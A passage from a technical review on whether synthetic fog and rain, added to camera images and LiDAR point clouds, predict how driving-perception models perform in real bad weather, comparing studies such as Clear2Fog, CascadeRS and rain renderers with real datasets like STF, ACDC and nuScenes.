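YOLOv11 scored lower on clear Cityscapes images than in ACDC's fog, so the 14-point difference in the first row can't come from the fog and must come mostly from the streets, objects and labels. Cityscapes scenes are crowded, with about 19 people and vehicles per image in the labelled training and validation images. The synthetic test predicts that fog with a MOR of 300 m lowers the score by 2.7 points, or 10%. Checking that prediction would require a clear-weather score on ACDC, which Aryashad and colleagues do not give.

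The loss also depends on the task. The same synthetic fog seems mild if only detection is measured, but it lowered panoptic quality, a score that combines labelling pixels with telling objects apart, to 57.9 on a scale where clear images score 100.

The scores in the second row, 31.1 in synthetic fog and 28.8 in real fog, are close only by coincidence. The two test sets contain different mixes of objects: people make up 69% of the labelled objects in the VOC test images but 27% of those in RTTS, where most of the objects are cars. And if RTTS were hard for the same reason as the synthetic images, training on synthetic fog should have improved the detector's score on both. It roughly doubled YOLOv3's score in synthetic fog, from 31.1 to 63.4, but raised its score on RTTS by only 2 points. These two results come from separate studies, so the training may differ in other ways, but such differences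 are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Either real fog hides objects in a way the formula doesn't reproduce, or RTTS would be hard for this detector in any weather.

None of the real-fog datasets has measured visibility, so nobody could match the severity of the synthetic fog to theirs. Dai and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a neural network trained to estimate β from images with synthetic fog. For pairs of real photographs from Foggy Zurich, its estimates matched people's judgments of which was foggier 89% of the time, although the pairs excluded close calls. That is good enough for sorting photographs into light and dense fog, but it doesn't establish that a real photograph labelled "0.01" has a MOR of 300 m, because the network learned what that density looks like only from fog generated by the formula.

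### Defogging that fails on real fog

Aryashad and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether removing fog from an image helps a detector. Their study also tests synthetic fog as a way to choose a remedy, which is how a team might use it in practice.

They tried filters, neural networks and image-editing models, alone and in combination, and reported YOLOv11's score on both datasets for 33 of these. On Foggy Cityscapes, 27 of the 33 raised the score. On ACDC's real fog, six of those 27 raised it, one left it unchanged and 20 lowered it.

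The six methods that lowered the score on synthetic fog also lowered it on real fog. This is weak evidence that a method can safely be dropped after a bad synthetic result, because most of the 33 methods failed on real fog anyway, and all 33 are different arrangements of a few components.

Tests on synthetic fog can favor a defogging network that makes detection worse on real roads, as two versions of DehazeFormer show. The version trained on Foggy Cityscapes raised YOLOv11's score on that dataset's synthetic fog from 22.95 to 25.57, almost exactly its clear-weather score of 25.60, but lowered its score on the real fog in ACDC from 37.32 to 35.63. A version trained on other images raised the synthetic-fog score only to 23.79, but it also raised the ACDC score, to 38.04.

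Aryashad and colleagues attribute the failure to synthetic fog being uniform and independent of depth. The fog in Foggy Cityscapes does vary with depth, so this explanation can't be quite right. The network more likely learned to reverse the one formula used to add the fog, including its single airlight and the faded camera noise it produces, neither of which appears in photographs of real fog.

### A reversal on real fog

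The most direct evidence comes from *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, in which Mohamed and Huang introduce Clear2Fog, software that adds fog to photographs. It first estimates distances from a single photograph. It then estimates the airlight, which is the light that fog scatters toward the camera, from pixels more than 1,000 m away, usually the sky. Finally, it makes the airlight grey and keeps its brightness within a range found in real fog.

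Mohamed and Huang analysed more than 2,000 daytime fog images and found that average airlight, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.64 in the STF dataset and 0.85 in ACDC. Camera exposure may account for much of the difference, but no single airlight setting suits both datasets.

They added fog to about 270,000 clear daytime images from the Waymo Open Dataset, a large set of American driving recordings. One version had a visibility of 150 m throughout. The other mixed five visibilities from 50 to 300 m. They then trained the detector Faster R-CNN on the clear images and on each foggy version, three times each, and tested it on other Waymo images and on 1,140 real fog images from STF. The mAP, here from 0 to 1, was:

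| Test images | Trained on clear images | Trained on fog, 150 m | Trained on fog, 50–300 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, clear | 0.3350 | 0.2927 | 0.3079 |
| Waymo, synthetic fog, 150 m | 0.2636 | 0.3191 | 0.3193 |
| Waymo, synthetic fog, 50–300 m | 0.2489 | 0.3046 | 0.3119 |
| STF, real fog | 0.0653 | 0.0630 | 0.0590 |

Both fog-trained detectors scored 21% higher than the clear-trained one in synthetic fog at 150 m, but 4% and 10% lower in real fog. The order in the last row is the reverse of that in the row above.

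The differences in real fog are small but consistent. Scores varied by only about 0.001 between training runs, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain the 0.0063 gap between the detector trained on clear images and the one trained on mixed fog. But all three runs used the same thousand test images, and the detectors might rank differently on another thousand.

Thin fog could produce part of this reversal even if Clear2Fog were perfect. The clear-trained detector is much more accurate than the fog-trained one in clear air. Their accuracy must be equal at some visibility between 150 m and clear air, and STF's "light fog" includes visibilities close to 1 km. If most of the 1,140 images have higher visibility than that point of equal accuracy, the clear-trained detector should do better. But thin fog alone doesn't explain why the detector trained on mixed fog comes last in real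 fog, since on clear images it beats the one trained at 150 m.

The result doesn't depend on Clear2Fog. Mohamed and Huang repeated the test with Multifog KITTI, an earlier dataset that adds fog with a visibility of 20 to 80 m to KITTI images. A detector trained on Multifog KITTI scored 0.0597 on STF, and one trained on clear KITTI images scored 0.0603, a difference within the variation between runs.

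The three detectors trained on Waymo images are also a special case, because the same software produced both the training fog and the test fog. The fog-trained detectors had therefore already seen the kind of fog they were tested on. Tests on synthetic fog may still rank detectors fairly when none of them has seen it in training, as in the comparison of segmentation models on ACDC.

### Scores near zero

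All of these detectors scored only about 0.06 on STF's fog, which matters more than the reversal. When Mohamed and Huang trained Faster R-CNN on about 800 of STF's real fog images, it scored 0.2553. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers all 1,140 images and the second only the 15% or so set aside for testing. Still, training on those 800 images gave about four times the score of training on 270,000 Waymo images, with or without added fog.

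Training on those 800 images adapted the detector to several things, including STF's camera, northern European roads in winter, the way STF's annotators drew boxes, and real fog. The scores don't separate these effects, but a simple calculation suggests that fog isn't the main one. Suppose real fog halves a detector's score, far more than the 21% that synthetic fog removes at 150 m. The clear-trained detector would then score 0.13 on STF in clear weather, still about 60% below its score on clear Waymo images. Fog would have to remove about 80% of the score to account for the whole difference.

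Detectors trained on clear-weather images from KITTI and Waymo scored 0.060 and 0.065 on STF, even though Waymo supplied about 36 times as many training images as KITTI, which has fewer than 7,500. This also suggests that something about STF lowers the scores of every detector trained on other datasets.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Both Style and Fog Matter*, tried to measure the effect of fog separately from the effect of a change in place and camera. They trained a segmentation model on Cityscapes and measured its uncertainty, the disagreement between predictions made from different layers of the network, on Cityscapes and on clear and foggy images of Zurich. Uncertainty rose by 0.089 from Cityscapes to clear Zurich, and by a further 0.033 when fog was added. The change of place and camera therefore raised uncertainty almost three times as much as the fog did. A model can be confidently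 wrong in fog, so this ratio is only a rough guide to how much each change increases error.

STF already contains the data needed for a proper check. A detector trained on its clear-weather frames would have been exposed to the camera, the roads and the labels, but not to the fog. The difference between its scores on held-out clear frames and on foggy frames would measure the effect of real fog much more closely. Adding Clear2Fog to the held-out clear frames would then test whether synthetic fog predicts that difference. Mohamed and Huang did not run this comparison.

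The clear-trained detector scored 0.26 in synthetic fog but only 0.065 in real fog, so using the synthetic score as a forecast would have severely underestimated the error. The gap is probably a poor measure of the fog software, because a perfect simulator applied to Waymo images would have underestimated the error in much the same way.

### The learning rate and the gain from pre-training

Mohamed and Huang also asked whether synthetic fog helps as pre-training, a first round of training before the detector sees real fog. The answer depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model. They tested on the held-out real fog from STF:

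| First round of training | Default learning rate | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| None, real fog only | 0.2553 | – |
| Waymo with Clear2Fog, 150 m | 0.2450 | 0.2567 |
| Waymo with Clear2Fog, 50–300 m | 0.2487 | 0.2610 |
| Multifog KITTI | 0.2357 | 0.2670 |

Pre-training on synthetic fog made the detector worse at the default rate but slightly better at ten times that rate. Mohamed and Huang report a gain of up to 0.0117 in their summary, but that gain came from Multifog KITTI, the older dataset. The best gain from Clear2Fog was 0.0057.

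Even these gains are uncertain. Mohamed and Huang compared the learning rates on the test images, so the best rate scored highest partly because it happened to suit those images. They compared every result with the real-only detector's single score of 0.2553, and they do not report whether a higher learning rate would have improved that detector too. They also give no result for a detector pre-trained on Waymo images without fog, which would have been trained on just as many streets, cars and pedestrians and might have gained just as much.

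### What looks real to people

Mohamed and Huang showed 22 people without specialist training 20 pairs of foggy images, each alongside the clear KITTI photograph it was made from. One image in each pair came from Clear2Fog and the other from Multifog KITTI, with matched visibility. The participants picked the Clear2Fog image as more realistic in 409 of 440 judgements (92.95%).

The detector's scores showed no such preference. In a separate test, Mohamed and Huang pre-trained detectors on KITTI images with each kind of fog added. They used the same distance estimates for both, so the fog differed mainly in the airlight. After further training on real fog, the detectors scored 0.2720 with Clear2Fog and 0.2787 with the settings of Multifog KITTI. Scores varied by more than 0.01 between runs, so this difference does not show that either fog works better.

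People and detectors probably depend on different features of an image. Multifog KITTI takes its distances from LiDAR, which doesn't reach the sky, and its images can show a clear background behind a foggy street. Its fog can also have a blue or green tint. People notice either fault immediately, but neither changes the outline of a cyclist 30 m away very much. The participants also had no real photograph of the same street in fog for comparison, so they judged the images against their own idea of fog.

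How an image looks has also been a misleading guide in defogging. Aryashad and colleagues had GPT-5 and 12 people rate defogged images, and the two sets of ratings agreed closely. Flux, an image-editing model given detailed instructions, was rated highest for how easily a detector should find objects in its images. But on Foggy Cityscapes, YOLOv11 scored 23.76 with Flux and 25.57 with a DehazeFormer trained on that dataset's synthetic fog. On the real fog in ACDC, Flux came out ahead, 37.78 to 35.63, so the raters may have noticed something that the synthetic test missed, though a comparison of only two methods is too little to tell.

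*FogDrive* reports that PSNR and SSIM, two standard image-quality measures of how closely a restored image matches the original, did not predict how well a detector performed on the restored image.

### What a training gain can prove

Papers on synthetic fog often cite a trained model's improvement on real fog as proof that the synthetic fog is realistic, which can easily lead to using the same images as a safety test. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two uses in their review, *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*. They call synthetic data an "enabler" when it improves a model in training and a "probe" when it is used to find where a model fails.

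Training on synthetic fog has improved performance on real fog in several cases. Dilation10 improved by 3 points on Foggy Driving, and more carefully rendered fog helped it more than crude fog did. Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*, trained models on 25,000 entirely computer-generated foggy street scenes. These models did better than earlier approaches on real fog in and around Zurich, and adding the earlier training images helped further. These results suggest that formula fog has something in common with real fog.

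Gains in real fog from training on synthetic fog support only the claim that the synthetic images present the right kind of difficulty. A model trained on faded, low-contrast cars may get better at finding faded cars in real fog, whether or not the training images faded them by the right amount. Predicting how often a detector will fail in real fog depends on that amount. Suppose a detector misses 30 of 100 pedestrians in real fog and 60 of 100 in synthetic fog with the same meteorological optical range (MOR). The synthetic images could be excellent training material, perhaps because they are too hard, but they would still overestimate the real miss rate by a factor of two.

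Training on images that don't imitate fog can also improve detection in real fog. *ERUP-YOLO* compares detectors that adjust each image before looking for objects in it. Three of them, trained with formula fog, scored 37.1 to 42.8 on the real fog in RTTS. ERUP-YOLO scored 49.8 after training on images altered at random by one of its own brightness and colour filters, with no formula fog. All four scored between 71.9 and 74.1 on synthetic fog, so the synthetic test gave almost no indication of the 13-point spread in real fog. Their scores on clear photographs ranked them in the same order as their scores on real fog. The synthetic scores reversed one pair, but only by a tenth of a point.

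Training on the same foggy images can help or hurt a model, depending on the learning rate. Clear2Fog's images made a detector worse at one learning rate and better at another. Sakaridis and colleagues found the same effect in 2017 but gave it little attention. Their 3-point gain came with a learning rate that shrank during training. With a constant rate, Dilation10 scored 34.4% after training on the same images, slightly below the 34.9% it had scored before any fog training. The learning rate doesn't change how closely an image resembles real fog, so a gain or loss in training is a poor measure of that resemblance.

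## Rendered rain against real rain in camera images

Fog droplets are too small to see individually, so fog software can treat them as a single haze. Raindrops can be several millimetres across, and those close to the camera each leave a visible mark. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (Halder, Lalonde and de Charette, 2019) presented software that computes these marks for a chosen rainfall rate and adds them to ordinary road photographs. *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (Tremblay, Halder and colleagues, 2020) extended this software. Both teams also tested their models on real rain.

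### From a rainfall rate to a rainy image

The software starts with a rainfall rate in millimetres per hour. Using standard measurements of rain from Ottawa, it calculates how many drops of each size are in the air and how fast they fall, up to about 10 m/s. It then tracks every drop of 1 mm or more past the camera, allowing for the car's speed.

A drop keeps falling while the shutter is open, so it appears as a streak. The streak's length is the fall speed times the exposure time. Wang, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *GSRAIN*, a newer renderer, fitted the fall speed V (in m/s) to measured drops of diameter D (in mm):

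V = −0.342·D² + 3.379·D + 0.340

A 2 mm drop therefore falls at 5.7 m/s. The longer its streak, the fainter it is, because the drop covers each point for a smaller part of the exposure. Wang and colleagues set the opacity to the drop's diameter divided by the length of the streak. For a 2 mm drop, their formulas give:

| Exposure | Where renderers assume it | Length of streak | Opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
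| 2 ms | KITTI images | 11 mm | 17% |
| 5 ms | Cityscapes images | 29 mm | 7% |
| 50 ms | GSRAIN | 290 mm | 0.7% |

Two cameras in the same shower can therefore record very different rain, so matching the severity requires matching the exposure as well as the rainfall rate. The 50 ms exposure is doubtful for daytime driving, because a car at 50 km/h moves 0.7 m in that time and a real camera would blur the nearby street as well.

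The software next calculates the streak's brightness. A raindrop acts as a wide-angle lens that gathers light from 165° of the scene, while a typical camera sees 70–100°, so the software estimates the light from outside the photograph. About 94% of the drop's light is refracted from that wide view, and the other 6% is reflected from the surroundings. Much of the light comes from the sky, so streaks show up mainly against dark backgrounds. Halder and colleagues take each streak's shape from a library of 20 streak images, each with 10 versions of the drop's wobble.

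Most drops are too far away to form a streak. At 50 mm/h, only 1.24% of them cover a pixel or more. The software draws the others as a veil, using a version of the scattering model in which the transmission depends on the rainfall rate R:

t = exp(−0.312·R^0.67·d)

The distance d must be in kilometres, because in metres the formula would make everything beyond about a metre invisible at 50 mm/h. In kilometres, the MOR is about 700 m at 50 mm/h and about 280 m at 200 mm/h. The camera then receives 81% of the direct light from a pedestrian 50 m away at the lower rate and 58% at the higher one. This is weak attenuation compared with the fog tests, so streaks must cause much of the degradation in how nearby objects appear.

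Finally, the software restores the photograph's original average brightness, as a camera's automatic exposure would. It doesn't add wet roads, splashes or water on the lens.

### Losses in rendered and real rain

Halder and colleagues ran six object detectors on KITTI images and six segmentation models on Cityscapes images, both with rendered rain of up to 200 mm/h. They reported losses of about 15% for detection and 60% for segmentation. At 200 mm/h, every detector lost at least 12% of its clear-weather score, and three lost 25–30%. ESPNet, a segmentation model that ranked among the top three in clear weather, lost 85% and came last.

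These losses are for extreme rain. On the same paper's scale, moderate rain is about 10 mm/h and heavy rain is above 50 mm/h. Rain of 200 mm/h usually lasts only a few minutes outside the tropics.

For real rain, the team used nuScenes, a driving dataset whose scenes have weather labels. The detector Faster R-CNN scored 19.5 in clear weather and 10.1 in rain, a 48% drop, about three times the 15% drop with rendered rain. But the detector had been trained on other datasets, and the rendered rain was added to KITTI images, so the difference between the two drops doesn't show how accurate the renderer is.

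Tremblay and colleagues made a closer comparison. They trained the detector YOLOv2 and the depth-estimation model Monodepth2 further on clear nuScenes images, then added rendered rain to other clear images from the same dataset. Because nuScenes has no pixel labels, they did not train the segmentation model, PSPNet, further, and they labelled 25 clear and 25 rainy images themselves.

| Task and model | Clear | Real rain | Change in real rain | Change in rendered rain, 200 mm/h |
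|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, YOLOv2 (mAP) | 32.5 | 16.3 | −50% | −41% |
| Segmentation, PSPNet (average precision) | 40.8 | 18.7 | −54% | about −60% or more, on Cityscapes |
| Depth, Monodepth2 (squared relative error) | 2.96 | 3.53 | +19% | about three times the clear error |

One of the paper's tables gives the detector's scores as 24.7 and 11.1 instead, which would be a loss of 55%.

Rendered rain underpredicted the loss in detection performance, even at 200 mm/h, a rate the real recordings almost certainly didn't reach. But it greatly overpredicted the depth error. The segmentation losses in rendered and real rain look similar, but they come from different datasets, and a test on 25 images per condition could easily be off by several points.

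Differences between the real and rendered images explain much of this pattern. Tremblay and colleagues describe the real images as dark and gloomy, with blurred drops on the lens and no visible falling rain. The renderer draws falling rain and keeps the original brightness, so the two tests measured different problems. The rendered streaks cover parts of the scene and change from frame to frame, which makes depth much harder to estimate.

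The detection comparison also has confounders. The rainy test images come from only 15 scenes, and the clear images come from different streets. If the rainy scenes contain more distant cars, part of the 50% loss is not due to rain.

To add the missing gloom and wetness, the team trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that learns to repaint clear images in the style of real rainy ones. Its images lowered YOLOv2's score about as much as rendered rain of 100 mm/h. When the team added streaks at 100 mm/h to the repainted images, the score fell to 7.5, well below the 16.3 in real rain. The combined method over-predicted the loss, perhaps because it added heavy streaks to scenes modelled on real rain that had no visible streaks. The GAN also tended to blur the whole image, because it couldn't separate the street from the drops on the lens in its training images.

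Training on rendered streaks raised YOLOv2's score in real rain from 16.3 to 19.7. The real images showed no streaks, so the detector can't have improved by learning to ignore them. As with fog, the gain is weak evidence that the synthetic weather was realistic.

### Four generators and the rain in ACDC

Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues (2026), in *Rain Beyond Streaks*, compared four ways of adding rain to Cityscapes images, then ran the same models on the real rain images in ACDC:

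- The streak renderer of Halder and colleagues, at 20 to 100 mm/h.
- Cityscapes-Rain, a dataset with streaks and fog at three strengths.
- TPSeNCE, a GAN that adds wet surfaces but has no control over the strength of the rain.
- CascadeRS, the team's own method, with ten strengths from 10 to 100 that have no physical units.

CascadeRS adds reflections to the road, then puddles, then fog, and finally rain streaks in ten layers at different depths. To make the reflections, it finds the highest row of the image that contains road or pavement and mirrors everything above that row onto the ground, with some blur. On a flat, open road this row is roughly the horizon, which is level with the camera. Anything lower than the camera, such as most headlamps, is below the row and gets no reflection, although lamps often produce the brightest reflections on a real wet road.

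Segmentation scores varied with both the rain generator and the segmentation model. The streak renderer lowered scores far below those in real rain. Cityscapes-Rain and TPSeNCE generally left scores close to clear-weather levels, so they underestimated the error in real rain. With CascadeRS, SegFormer's scores largely overlapped with its scores in real rain, but FastSeg and GCNet degraded more than they did in real rain.

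For two of the models, Tijink and colleagues report the scores that a generator would have to reproduce. SegFormer-B2, a mid-sized version of SegFormer, scored 68.1 mIoU on clear Cityscapes images and 42.6 in ACDC's rain, while GCNet fell from 71.6 to 35.5. GCNet was therefore the better model in clear weather but the worse one in real rain. CascadeRS also lowered GCNet's score more, so it provided a useful warning that the clear-weather scores did not, but one pair of models is very little evidence.

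The overlap for SegFormer is less impressive than it sounds, because the comparison pools all ten strengths of CascadeRS, from light rain that barely affects the model to heavy rain that pushes its score below the one for real rain. Any generator with a wide enough range would overlap with real rain somewhere. CascadeRS also uses SegFormer to find the road before drawing reflections on it. SegFormer might do unusually well on these images because the reflections stay within the area it has already labelled as ground.

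Pooling also affects the verdict on the streak renderer, because most of its settings were above 50 mm/h. The scores of an object detector, DINO Teacher, show how much the setting matters. They are average precision, from 0 to 100, averaged over several overlap thresholds:

| Images | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear Cityscapes | – | 32.2 |
| Real ACDC rain | not measured | 19.1 |
| Streak renderer | 20, 60, 100 mm/h | 28.0, 20.5, 11.7 |
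| Cityscapes-Rain | light, medium, heavy | 35.6, 34.8, 29.7 |
| TPSeNCE | – | 28.0 |
| CascadeRS | 10, 50, 100 | 30.8, 26.4, 19.9 |

The streak renderer matches the real score at about 67 mm/h. If the rain in ACDC fell at 20 mm/h, the renderer under-predicted the loss, taking off 4 points where real rain took off 13, but if it fell at 100 mm/h, the renderer over-predicted the loss. Nobody measured the rate, so the test isn't matched for severity and the scores are compatible with either conclusion. Weather records can't supply the rate because, as Halder and colleagues point out, stations report hourly averages. An hourly total of 5 mm could be steady light rain or a six-minute burst at 50 mm/h.

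The Cityscapes-Rain scores probably can't be compared directly with the clear score in the table. The detector did better in Cityscapes-Rain's light rain than on clear images, and its score for small objects more than doubled, from 5.9 to 13.3. Rain is unlikely to have caused that improvement, and Cityscapes-Rain probably covers an easier selection of street scenes. Within Cityscapes-Rain, the detector's score fell by about 17% from light to heavy rain.

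ACDC's streets also differ from those in Cityscapes, which could explain part of the drop in GCNet's score for people, from 75.7 on clear Cityscapes images to 2.4 in ACDC's rain. People cover 1.30% of the pixels in the Cityscapes test images but 0.07% in ACDC's rainy images. A model that labeled every person perfectly but also mistook another 0.07% of the image for people would score 95 on Cityscapes and 50 on ACDC, even if rain had no effect on its labels. As with fog, using ACDC's own clear views as the starting images would remove much of this difference.

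Realism again poorly predicted how the images affected the detector. Tijink and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images using features extracted by a neural network and is lower when the sets are more alike. Clear Cityscapes images had an FID of 118 from ACDC's rain images. CascadeRS scored 99 at its lightest setting and 165 at its heaviest, so by this measure its heaviest rain looked less like real rain than the clear images did. Yet the heaviest setting came closest to the real detection score, and the lightest was furthest from it. A developer who chose the setting with the lowest FID would have predicted a loss of 1.4 points instead of 13.1.

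### Wet roads and reflections

CascadeRS can add its effects one at a time, so Tijink and colleagues could test which ones matter. They ran SegFormer-B2 and FastSeg on images with streaks and fog, then with reflections added, and then with puddles as well. Reflections lowered accuracy the most, while puddles lowered it only slightly further.

This result depends partly on how strongly CascadeRS draws each effect. Its reflections can replace up to 75% of the road's original appearance, and weaker reflections would presumably do less harm. The order in which the effects are added could matter too, because a model that already performs worse with streaks may be more sensitive to the next effect.

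Real rain gives some independent support. GCNet's score for the road was 97.7 on clear Cityscapes images but 59.3 in ACDC's rain. Tijink and colleagues then retrained both segmentation models with CascadeRS rain on 30% of the training images and tested them again on real rain:

| Model | Class | Trained on clear images | Trained with CascadeRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B2 | Road | 64.1 | 74.6 |
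| SegFormer-B2 | Sidewalk | 35.8 | 48.7 |
| GCNet | Road | 59.3 | 78.7 |
| GCNet | Sidewalk | 25.3 | 48.7 |

The gains are large and occur in the classes that reflections change most. Both models probably performed poorly on real wet ground, and the synthetic reflections probably resembled it enough to help. In a separate test with rain on 9% of the images, training on Cityscapes-Rain, which has no wet surfaces, lowered SegFormer-B2's mIoU on ACDC from 42.6 to 38.8. Training with the same share of CascadeRS images left it almost unchanged at 42.7.

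But not every result improved. With 30% rainy images, SegFormer-B2's score fell by 13 points for buses and 11 for bicycles, and its mIoU barely changed. GCNet's mIoU rose by 4 points, though that result comes from a single training run. Retraining DINO Teacher on rainy images didn't consistently improve object detection. Tijink and colleagues point out that the model detects only people and vehicles, so better recognition of wet roads can't raise its score.

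Tests that use Halder and colleagues' renderer would miss this kind of failure. A segmentation model could pass a test with heavy streaks and still label road that reflects the sky as something else. That error would affect a system that plans its path from the labelled road surface, even if the detector found every car.

### Water on the lens or windscreen

Both real datasets show drops on the glass in front of the camera. The streak renderer, CascadeRS and most other generators don't model these drops.

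Drops on the windscreen can hide far more than falling ones. A drop 5 mm wide on a windscreen 10 cm in front of the camera covers as much of the view as an object 1 m wide 20 m away. A falling 2 mm drop 3 m from the camera covers only as much as an object about 13 mm wide at 20 m. The drop on the glass is badly out of focus, so it blurs a pedestrian behind it and may not hide them completely. But it can stay in place for many frames, until a wiper or the wind removes it, while the streak from a falling drop is gone by the next frame.

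Hao, You and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Synthetic Photorealistic Raindrop for Single Image Raindrop Removal*, argue that too many factors affect how a raindrop on a lens or windshield looks for a simple model to work. They rendered drops by modelling the physics of the water, the shape of the drop and the light passing through it, and used them to train software that removes drops from images. For comparison with real drops, Soboleva and Shipitko (2021), in *Raindrops on Windshield*, published 8,190 real images, 3,390 of them with drops.

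*I Can See Clearly Now* (2019) describes a better test setup, with two cameras mounted very close together, one with a wet lens and the other with a dry one. Both record the same street at the same moment, so the traffic, light and season are identical. Water on the lens would therefore cause almost all of a detector's extra misses in the wet view. A tester could then add synthetic drops to the dry view and check whether the detector misses the same pedestrians.

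Fursa, Fandi and colleagues (2021), in *Worsening Perception*, took a different approach. They wanted to test an autonomous racing car's other software with realistically bad input, so they cared about the detector's errors and not about how the images looked. Their detector, YOLOv3-tiny, looked for the cones marking a track. They sprayed water on a real camera lens, and five people sorted the recordings by how badly the drops obscured the view. The mAP, from 0 to 1, was:

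| Images | mAP |
|---|---|
| Real track, dry lens | 0.793 |
| Real track, very light drops | 0.796 |
| Real track, light drops | 0.763 |
| Real track, moderate drops | 0.730 |
| Real track, heavy drops | 0.587 |
| Simulated track, no drops | 0.715 |

The synthetic drops were partly transparent circles at random positions. A single number between 0 and 1 set their strength. Fursa and colleagues added the circles to clear images and increased the strength until the detector's score fell to the score measured with real drops. They also added them to images from a simulated copy of the track, where the score stayed about 8 percentage points lower than on real images at the same strength.

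Before any drops were added, the detector already scored 0.793 on the real track and 0.715 on the simulated one, so the drops did not cause that gap. The likely reason is that the detector had learned only from real images and the simulator's graphics were fairly basic. As the drop effect got stronger, both scores fell at about the same rate.

A tester therefore has to choose whether to match the loss from rain or the total score. In the simulator, a strength of 0.55 lowered the score from 0.715 to 0.490. The decline was roughly linear, so the loss of 0.206 from heavy real drops corresponds to a strength of about 0.5. That setting gives the right loss but a total score of about 0.51, which is 0.08 too low. A strength of about 0.3 gives the right total, 0.587, but the drops then cause a loss of only 0.128, and the simulator's poor graphics cause the rest. If the team later improved the graphics,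 the score would rise, and the drops would be much too weak to match real rain.

### Why a tuned match isn't a prediction

Fursa and colleagues conclude that adjusting one parameter can reproduce the loss accurately. This may be enough for their purpose, which was to give the rest of the car's software a realistic number of errors. But it is calibration, because they set the parameter to match a loss they already knew. Black squares or random noise could have passed the same test, as long as some setting produced the same loss.

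A synthetic result counts as a prediction only if its settings were chosen without using the real errors it will be compared with. The match with YOLOv3-tiny could not have turned out wrong, because the strength of the circles was chosen to produce it. To make a prediction that could, a tester could keep that strength, run a different detector on the same images, and compare its loss there with its loss on the real wet-lens recordings. The tester could also measure how much of the lens the water covers, use the moderate drops to relate that area to the strength of the circles, and then predict the score with heavy drops.

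The detection scores from Tijink and colleagues allow a check of this kind. Suppose a developer chooses the CascadeRS strength that best matches the overall score in real rain, which is 100, and does the same with the streak renderer, for which the closest tested rate is 60 mm/h. The scores for objects of different sizes played no direct part in that choice:

| Images | All objects | Small | Medium | Large |
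|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Cityscapes | 32.2 | 5.9 | 31.0 | 57.3 |
| Real ACDC rain | 19.1 | 3.8 | 21.5 | 41.7 |
| CascadeRS, strength 100 | 19.9 | 1.1 | 14.2 | 46.8 |
| Streak renderer, 60 mm/h | 20.5 | 1.7 | 15.2 | 45.4 |

Both generators lower the scores for small and medium objects too much and the score for large objects too little. With CascadeRS, large objects lose 10.5 points, compared with 15.6 in real rain. Large objects are usually the closest, so the tuned test underestimates how much rain affects detection of the vehicles and people that a car has the least time to avoid. The lack of drops on the windscreen in the synthetic images could explain this, since drops blur near and far objects alike, while a veil mainly hides distant ones. Differences between the streets in ACDC and Cityscapes could also contribute.

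For GSRAIN, Wang and colleagues fitted the raindrops' sizes, speeds and number to measured rain of up to 13 mm/h, not to a detector's known errors, so a detector's response to their images is a genuine prediction. As the rendered rain got heavier, two detectors' confidence in a distant dark car fell from 0.6–0.8 to about 0.4, while their confidence in a nearby pale car stayed at about 0.85. The team says this follows the trend expected in real rain, but almost any way of degrading an image would affect the distant car first. They did not compare the size of the fall in confidence with recordings in real rain of the same rate.

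Some recordings have known rain rates, though the rain in them is artificial. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) describes 1,231 images of a red car and a dummy pedestrian at distances of 4 to 250 m, taken in clear daylight and in rain of 64 mm/h by day and night. A tester could render rain of 64 mm/h onto the clear daylight images and check whether a detector loses the dummy at the same distance as in the rainy daylight images. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) covers rain at 10, 25 and 50 mm/h and includes drop sizes.

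A test that compares rendered rain with sprinkler rain needs a rain rate measured near the camera's line of sight, not the sprinkler's nominal setting. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites calibration work at one test site where a nominal 50 mm/h averaged about 31 mm/h. Even a perfect renderer set to 50 mm/h would appear to over-predict the errors at that site.

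## Simulated rain and fog in LiDAR against recorded weather

A LiDAR sends out a short laser pulse and measures the time τ until an echo comes back. The distance is c·τ/2, where c is the speed of light, so the echo from a car 30 m away takes 200 nanoseconds. A scanner on a car's roof can repeat this more than a million times a second, and each echo becomes one point with a position and an intensity. A detector then searches the points for groups shaped like cars or people.

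Fog and rain droplets scatter part of the LiDAR pulse on the way out and part of the echo on the way back, which weakens the object's echo. Droplets near the sensor also reflect some light straight back, and the scanner can register this as an object. A point from a clear recording can therefore stay where it is, vanish, or move to mid-air a few metres from the sensor.

### One point in fog

Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, model these outcomes with two echoes, one from the solid object (the "hard target") and one from the fog in front of it (the "soft target"). *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* reuses their model for its own LiDAR data and notes that there is no established standard for simulating fog in point clouds.

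The object's echo is its clear-air echo, weakened over both legs of the trip. For an object at distance R₀,

P_object = P_clear·exp(−2·β·R₀).

In fog with a MOR of 50 m, about 17% of the light reaches a car 30 m away. About 17% of the reflected light makes it back, so the echo is 2.7% as strong as in clear air.

Fog at a distance r, anywhere in front of the object, adds an echo proportional to

b·ξ(r)·exp(−2·β·r)/r².

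The backscatter coefficient b measures how much light the droplets send straight back, and Hahner and colleagues set it to 0.046/MOR. The factor ξ(r) rises from 0 to 1 over the first metre or two, because the laser and receiver sit side by side and the beam right in front of the sensor is outside the receiver's field of view. Dividing by r² gives the most weight to the nearest fog within that field of view. Because the pulse is several metres long, echoes from different depths of fog overlap, and the software adds them up numerically.

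The table follows a point on an object 30 m away, using the published settings and assuming that the receiver sees the whole beam from 1 m onwards. Echo strengths are shares of the object's clear-air echo. The last two columns show what a scanner would report if it kept only the strongest echo and ignored anything below a threshold:

| MOR | Object's echo | Fog's strongest echo | Threshold of 1% | Threshold of 2% |
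|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 17% | 0.5% | stays | stays |
| 50 m | 2.7% | 1.0% | stays | stays |
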